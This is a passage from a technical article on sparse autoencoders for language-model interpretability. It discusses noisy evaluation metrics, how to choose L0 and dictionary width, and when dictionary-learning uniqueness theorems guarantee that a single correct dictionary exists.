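Shuffling the decoder destroys the reconstruction but doesn't change the results of probing or the description test, because both use only the encoder. This helps explain the results with random decoders, since training still shaped the encoder in those versions. The decoder measure $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses only the decoder, but it would also be unchanged, because shuffling the directions doesn't alter the angles between them. Causal editing uses both the encoder and the decoder, and its score dropped sharply.

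Random variation between runs also limits the tests. Chanin evaluated a fixed autoencoder five times with different random seeds and calculated the smallest reliable difference between two single runs. This difference is 0.008 for the wider probing test with five latents and 0.035 for the standard test with one latent. When he compared four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder, only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked $c_{\text{dec}}$ with the wider, more reliable kind of probing.

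### Choosing settings with imperfect tests

A dictionary doesn't seem to need the true width to be useful. Autoencoders with a quarter of the needed latents still learned good detectors for many common features. The case for using the true L0 is stronger, because an L0 far below it harms recovery in both the small and the large synthetic models. But the firing score was often better at an L0 below the estimated 25, and autoencoders could also learn good directions at an L0 far above it.

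An SAE can fail to recover the features even when its L0 and dictionary size are both right. Weak latents at an L0 of 100, for example, could result from the wrong L0 or from a training method that would fail at any L0. Sweeping L0 with two SAE designs would help to separate these explanations. If both designs improve at the same L0, the improvement is more likely due to the data than to the training method.

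The tests can rule out very bad settings but often can't choose between neighbouring ones. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their partly random versions alongside any new design, and the same comparison could help choose L0. Scores can rise with L0 even when the dictionary is largely random. In their Gemma experiments, the version close to its random start scored 0.78 on causal editing at an L0 of 320, up from 0.73 at 160. An improvement that also appears in the random version is no evidence that the higher L0 finds more features, so a trainer should look at how much the gap between the trained and random versions grows. This would at least double the compute for a sweep, and most tests would need several runs at each L0 to measure the gap reliably.

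## When does theory guarantee a single right dictionary?

Even with the right L0 and width, an autoencoder may miss the features because the data allow several equally good dictionaries. No training method could then reliably find the right one. Mathematicians studied this possibility long before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models, and they divide it into two problems. The easier one is to determine whether an activation has only one sparse code, meaning one set of active directions and values, for a known dictionary. The harder one is to determine whether the data allow only one dictionary.

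Both kinds of uniqueness theorem exist, but language models violate important assumptions of each. The hardest assumption to avoid is that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other.

### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ active directions, rebuild the same activation exactly. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most $2k$ directions that sums to zero. If no set of $2k$ or fewer directions can cancel in this way, the code is unique. The size of the smallest set that can cancel is called the dictionary's spark, so this condition requires a spark larger than $2k$.

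Computing the spark of a large dictionary would mean checking an enormous number of sets of directions. The mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, gives a bound on the spark that is easier to compute.

Suppose $s$ directions of length one cancel, and the first has the largest weight. Each of the other $s-1$ directions can cancel at most a fraction $\mu$ of the first, so $(s-1)\mu$ must be at least 1. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and the code is unique if

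$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right) .$$

This condition goes back to Donoho and Elad's *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (2003). *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives it in this form.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have 32,768 directions in 2,304 dimensions. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) gives a lower bound of $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$ on the coherence of $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, which is about 0.020 here. Even a dictionary with that coherence would guarantee a unique code only up to 25 active directions, far below the estimated L0 of 200 to 250.

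Real dictionaries have higher coherence. For random directions, the largest cosine would be about 0.12, so the guarantee would cover only 4 active directions. Some of Google's autoencoders for the same layer contain pairs of latents with a cosine above 0.97, and for those autoencoders the guarantee covers only one active latent.

Despite these numbers, codes with 200 active latents could still be unique. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it allows for the worst case, in which all the overlaps reinforce each other. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary has unique codes as long as $2k$ is no larger than the number of dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, this would allow 1,152 active directions.

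That higher limit applies only to exact sums. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, note that finding sparse codes in noisy data is generally unstable, but prove that it is stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. If two directions have a cosine of 0.97, replacing one with the other leaves an error of only 6% of the squared length, so an autoencoder that leaves 15% of the variance unexplained could easily use one in place of the other.

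### The typical case

Compressed sensing studies how many measurements are needed to recover a sparse list of numbers. For an activation, the list holds the strengths of all the features, and each dimension of the activation is one measurement. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) cites a result that $2k\ln(n/k) + \tfrac54 k$ random measurements are enough to recover, with high probability, a list of $n$ numbers of which $k$ are nonzero. The recovery method picks the list with the smallest L1 norm among those that reproduce the measurements exactly.

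People often use only the first term, $2k\ln(n/k)$, as a rule of thumb. The table applies this rule and the coherence bound to settings from earlier sections. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from published results.

| Setting | Dimensions available | Active directions | Dimensions required by the rule | Active directions covered by the coherence bound, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
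| Gemma 2 2B, 32,768 directions | 2,304 | 200 | about 2,040 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a million directions | 2,304 | 200 | about 3,400 | 24 |
| SynthSAEBench, 16,384 directions | 768 | 34 | about 420 | 14 |
| Korznikov and colleagues' data, 3,200 directions | 100 | 20 | about 200 | 5 |

An L0 of 200 in Gemma 2 2B is just within the limit, since it requires about 2,290 dimensions when the second term of the bound is included. An L0 of 250 would require about 2,440 even without that term. If the network has a million features, the rule allows only about 130 to be active at once. The relevant $n$ is the number of features in the network, which nobody knows, not the number of latents the trainer chose.

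The rule assumes random directions and no noise. Trained directions form clusters, which makes recovery harder. An ordinary encoder is also weaker than the recovery method behind the rule, because it computes all its latents in a single pass. On the other hand, some features are much more common than others, and a method that knew their frequencies could use them to rule out unlikely codes. So the rule is better for spotting settings where recovery is hopeless than for choosing a precise L0.

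Even in the last row's setting, TopK recovered nearly all the directions when the features were equally common, because training draws on many inputs. But the code for one input has to come from 100 numbers, so an autoencoder could have the right dictionary and still activate the wrong latents.

### Data that allow only one dictionary

No amount of data can determine the order of a dictionary's directions, or distinguish a long direction with small values from a short one with large values. In theorems about dictionaries, two dictionaries that differ only in these ways count as the same.

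To see how data can determine the rest, suppose that every input contains two features with varying strengths. The inputs with $f_1$ and $f_2$ fill part of one plane, and those with $f_1$ and $f_3$ fill part of another. The two planes cross along the line through $f_1$. Another dictionary of the same size that also has two active directions per input must cover the same planes with pairs of its own directions. It can cover every plane only if it has a direction along each line where planes cross, so it must contain $f_1$.

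*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves uniqueness for any number $k$ of active features. If the spark of the true dictionary is larger than $2k$ and the data include enough inputs for every possible set of $k$ features, any learning method that reconstructs the data with $k$ active directions per input must have found the true dictionary. If the feature strengths are random, $k+1$ inputs per set are enough, with probability one.

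The number of inputs the theorem's guarantee requires grows very quickly. With 5 features and 2 active, 30 inputs are enough. With 50 features and 11 active, the guarantee requires about 450 billion, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recovered 50 features from 15 million inputs. With 32,768 features and 200 active, it requires about $10^{530}$. Much less data may be enough in practice, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

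Garfinkle and Hillar relax several of these conditions. They allow a small amount of noise, and the error in the recovered directions grows in proportion to the noise. The data also don't have to include every set of features, as long as, for each feature, the sets that contain it have no other feature in common.

Their theorem also covers dictionaries that are too wide. If $m$ is the number of features, $\bar m$ the number of latents, and each feature occurs in $r$ different sets, the dictionary contains at least

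$$m - (r-1)(\bar m - m)$$

of the true directions, up to the error from the noise. Imagine 10,000 features arranged in a grid of 100 by 100, where each input activates one whole row or one whole column. Each feature then occurs in two sets, so a dictionary of 11,000 latents must contain at least 9,000 of the true directions. If each feature occurred in ten sets, the guarantee would drop to 1,000.

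The theorem also implies that no dictionary with fewer than $m$ directions can reconstruct the data to within a small enough error at the given $k$. In this ideal case, the right width is the smallest one whose reconstruction error reaches the noise level. Applying this to a language model would require knowing $k$ and the noise level, and OpenAI's error curves show no width at which the error stops falling.

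Other results cover one training objective instead of all possible methods. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, look for the dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly with the smallest L1 norm. They prove that the true dictionary is a local minimum of this objective if its directions are different enough from one another and its features occur independently, even if some inputs have many active features. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local identifiability of l1-minimization dictionary learning*, find almost exactly where this stops being true. For a dictionary with coherence $\mu$, the average number of active features can be up to order $1/\mu^2$. Beyond that, the true dictionary is generally no longer a local minimum.

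| | Features in each input | Which features occur together | Dictionary size | Inputs needed for $m$ features | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | At most $k$, no noise | Every set of $k$ | Known | $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ | Only one dictionary fits |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | At most $k$, small noise | Enough sets to separate each feature from the others | Upper limit known | Still grows combinatorially | Some or all directions are nearly right |
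| Gribonval and Schnass | Varies, no noise | Independent | Equal to the number of dimensions | Order of $m\ln m$ | Local minimum |
| Wu and Yu | Order of $1/\mu^2$ on average, no noise | Independent, or random sets of equal size | Equal to the number of dimensions | Order of $m\ln m$ | Local minimum, with a nearly exact limit |

For 2,304 features, $m\ln m$ is about 18,000, which is easily manageable. However, the two local results exclude superposition because they allow no more features than dimensions. They also show only that training would stay at the true dictionary if it started close enough, not that it would get there from a random start.

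### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

Recent papers apply these ideas to sparse autoencoders. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability researchers should prioritise features that stay the same between training runs, relies on the spark condition and varied strengths. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the smallest set of features that meets its conditions is unique, even when the number of features is unknown. The result requires that each input contain a limited number of features and that the features be nearly perpendicular.

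*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are the unique best solution under the autoencoder's own loss if they are so rare that an input almost never contains two, the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as there are features, and no two feature directions have a positive cosine. By a standard result in geometry, at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy the last condition. Gemma 2 2B would therefore have room for only 4,608 such features, fewer than the number of latents in most of the autoencoders trained on it.

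In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when two training runs would agree on both the dictionary and the codes. They first prove that two runs can agree on the dictionary but not on the codes. In their construction, some directions lie in the same plane, for example $e_1$, $e_2$, $e_1 + 0.5e_2$ and $0.5e_1 + e_2$. The activation $e_1 + e_2$ is the sum of the first two directions, but also two thirds of the sum of the last two. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation exactly.

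This is an extreme case, since all the directions in the constructed dictionary lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions. But it shows that the similarity between two dictionaries can overestimate how much the two autoencoders agree.

Their positive result uses the restricted isometry property, which requires the length of a code to match the length of its reconstruction:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2 .$$

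Lee and colleagues compared the same two lengths, but only for the values the autoencoder produced. Here the inequality has to hold for every choice of values on certain groups of latents, because the difference between two codes that reconstruct the same activation decodes to a vector of length zero. Checking every possible group is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the inequality only for groups formed by combining the active latents of any two inputs in the data.

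Two autoencoders of the same size and sparsity have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if they meet this condition, meet two assumptions about variety, and have a small error on almost every input. The difference goes to zero as the error does.

The first assumption is that, for every latent, some pairs of inputs share that active latent and no other. The second is that the values of the $k$ active latents can vary freely. Nelson and colleagues strengthened the second assumption after the paper was accepted, when they checked the proof with Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, and found the original version too weak.

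They consider it pathological for a code to use $k$ latents to describe fewer than $k$ independent variations. But this happens in noiseless synthetic data when L0 is too high, such as when an autoencoder uses 18 active latents for 11 features. It may also happen when many redundant latents represent one curved concept, as Bhalla and colleagues saw in Llama 3.1 8B. Noise can add enough variation to meet the assumption formally, but the guarantee would then probably be very loose.

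The researchers trained each sparse autoencoder design several times on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and compared the runs. The autoencoders had 4,096 latents and an L0 of 40. The last design replaces the usual encoder with one that refines its codes in several steps.

| Design | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity between runs | Overlap of active latents between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
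| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| TopK with negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| The same, with a penalty for violating the isometry condition | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same, with a multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one. For TopK, an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents matched on a typical input, even though the dictionaries looked fairly similar.

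The results don't follow the theorem closely. The penalty made the dictionary satisfy the isometry condition better, but the overlap fell. Runs of the design with the lowest error agreed least with each other. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the main obstacle, but acknowledge that the autoencoders may also be too small. Either way, an error of around 0.15 is too large for a theorem about small errors to guarantee much.

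Their theorem also can't be used to choose the width or L0. It applies to two autoencoders with the same width and L0, so it could hold at several widths, with a different stable dictionary at each.

### Features that no optimal dictionary can contain

Uniqueness theorems rely on assumptions about the features. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) instead derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever the data. He studies the loss with squared error and an L1 penalty, and assumes the code is optimal, which excludes the effects of an imperfect encoder.

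For two latents that are each silent on some inputs, one of his conditions reduces to

$$(1 - \cos\theta)\,\bar z_2 \le \max_{z_1 = 0} z_2 ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between their directions, $\bar z_2$ is the average value of the second latent, and the right-hand side is the second latent's highest value on inputs where the first is silent. If the two directions are perpendicular, the second latent must sometimes reach at least its average value while the first is silent. Independent sparse features meet this condition easily.

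The condition fails when features form a hierarchy. Suppose the first latent represents "dog" and the second "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is too, so the right-hand side is zero, while the left-hand side is positive unless the two directions are identical. The pair therefore can't appear in an optimal dictionary at any angle, penalty weight or width. Absorption avoids this problem by replacing "dog" with "other dog", which never fires together with "labrador".

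Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 latents, or about 14 million ordered pairs, he found no violations on the kind of text used for training, but he did find some on French, German or computer code. The lack of violations on training-type text suggests that training came close to an optimum in this respect. It also means that none of these latents fired only when another one did, although language is full of concepts related in that way. The absence of nested latents is therefore not evidence that the network lacks nested concepts.

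His analysis also explains why splitting continues as a dictionary grows. As with absorption, one latent pointing straight at an activation has a smaller L1 penalty than two latents that share it. So with enough latents, giving each data point its own latent is an optimal solution.

Sometimes a smaller dictionary does as well. Dorrell shows that an extra latent can't help once the reconstruction error of every activation has length at most the penalty parameter $\lambda$. For very small $\lambda$, the smallest such dictionary has one latent for each distinct direction from the bias to a data point. The three-word language from the start would need three latents, one for each word. So the objective does have a right width, but this width is the number of distinct combinations of concepts rather than the number of concepts.

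Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets them can still be wrong. They also don't apply directly to TopK designs, which have no L1 penalty.

### What breaks in a language model

Some of the guarantees still hold when features are correlated. The results of Gribonval and Schnass and of Wu and Yu do not apply, because they assume independence or random sets. The theorems based on crossing planes need only enough different combinations to occur, however rarely. But they concern dictionaries that reconstruct nearly perfectly with enough active latents. When L0 is too low for that, correlated features still mix, as the earlier experiments showed.

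Hierarchy is a more basic problem. Every set or input that contains "poodle" also contains "dog", so "poodle" is never the only feature they share. This violates both Garfinkle and Hillar's condition and Nelson and colleagues' condition. The data therefore can't separate "poodle" from "dog that is a poodle", and a preference for sparsity favours the second.

The theorems that allow noise require it to be small. An autoencoder's reconstruction error is large, and part of it may be rare features or curved concepts instead of random noise. The true dictionary size is also unknown, and a guarantee that tolerates a slightly oversized dictionary weakens as the excess grows. In Hillar and Sommer's theorem and in Garfinkle and Hillar's, $k$ is the largest number of features in any input, while the true L0 is an average that some inputs will exceed.

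The theorems can still help interpret experiments. If two runs with the same settings learn different dictionaries, training failed to reach a good solution or the data and the dictionary don't meet the conditions for uniqueness. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the dictionary is right, because when one feature is a special case of another, the absorbing dictionary is the best solution and every well-trained run should find the same wrong dictionary.
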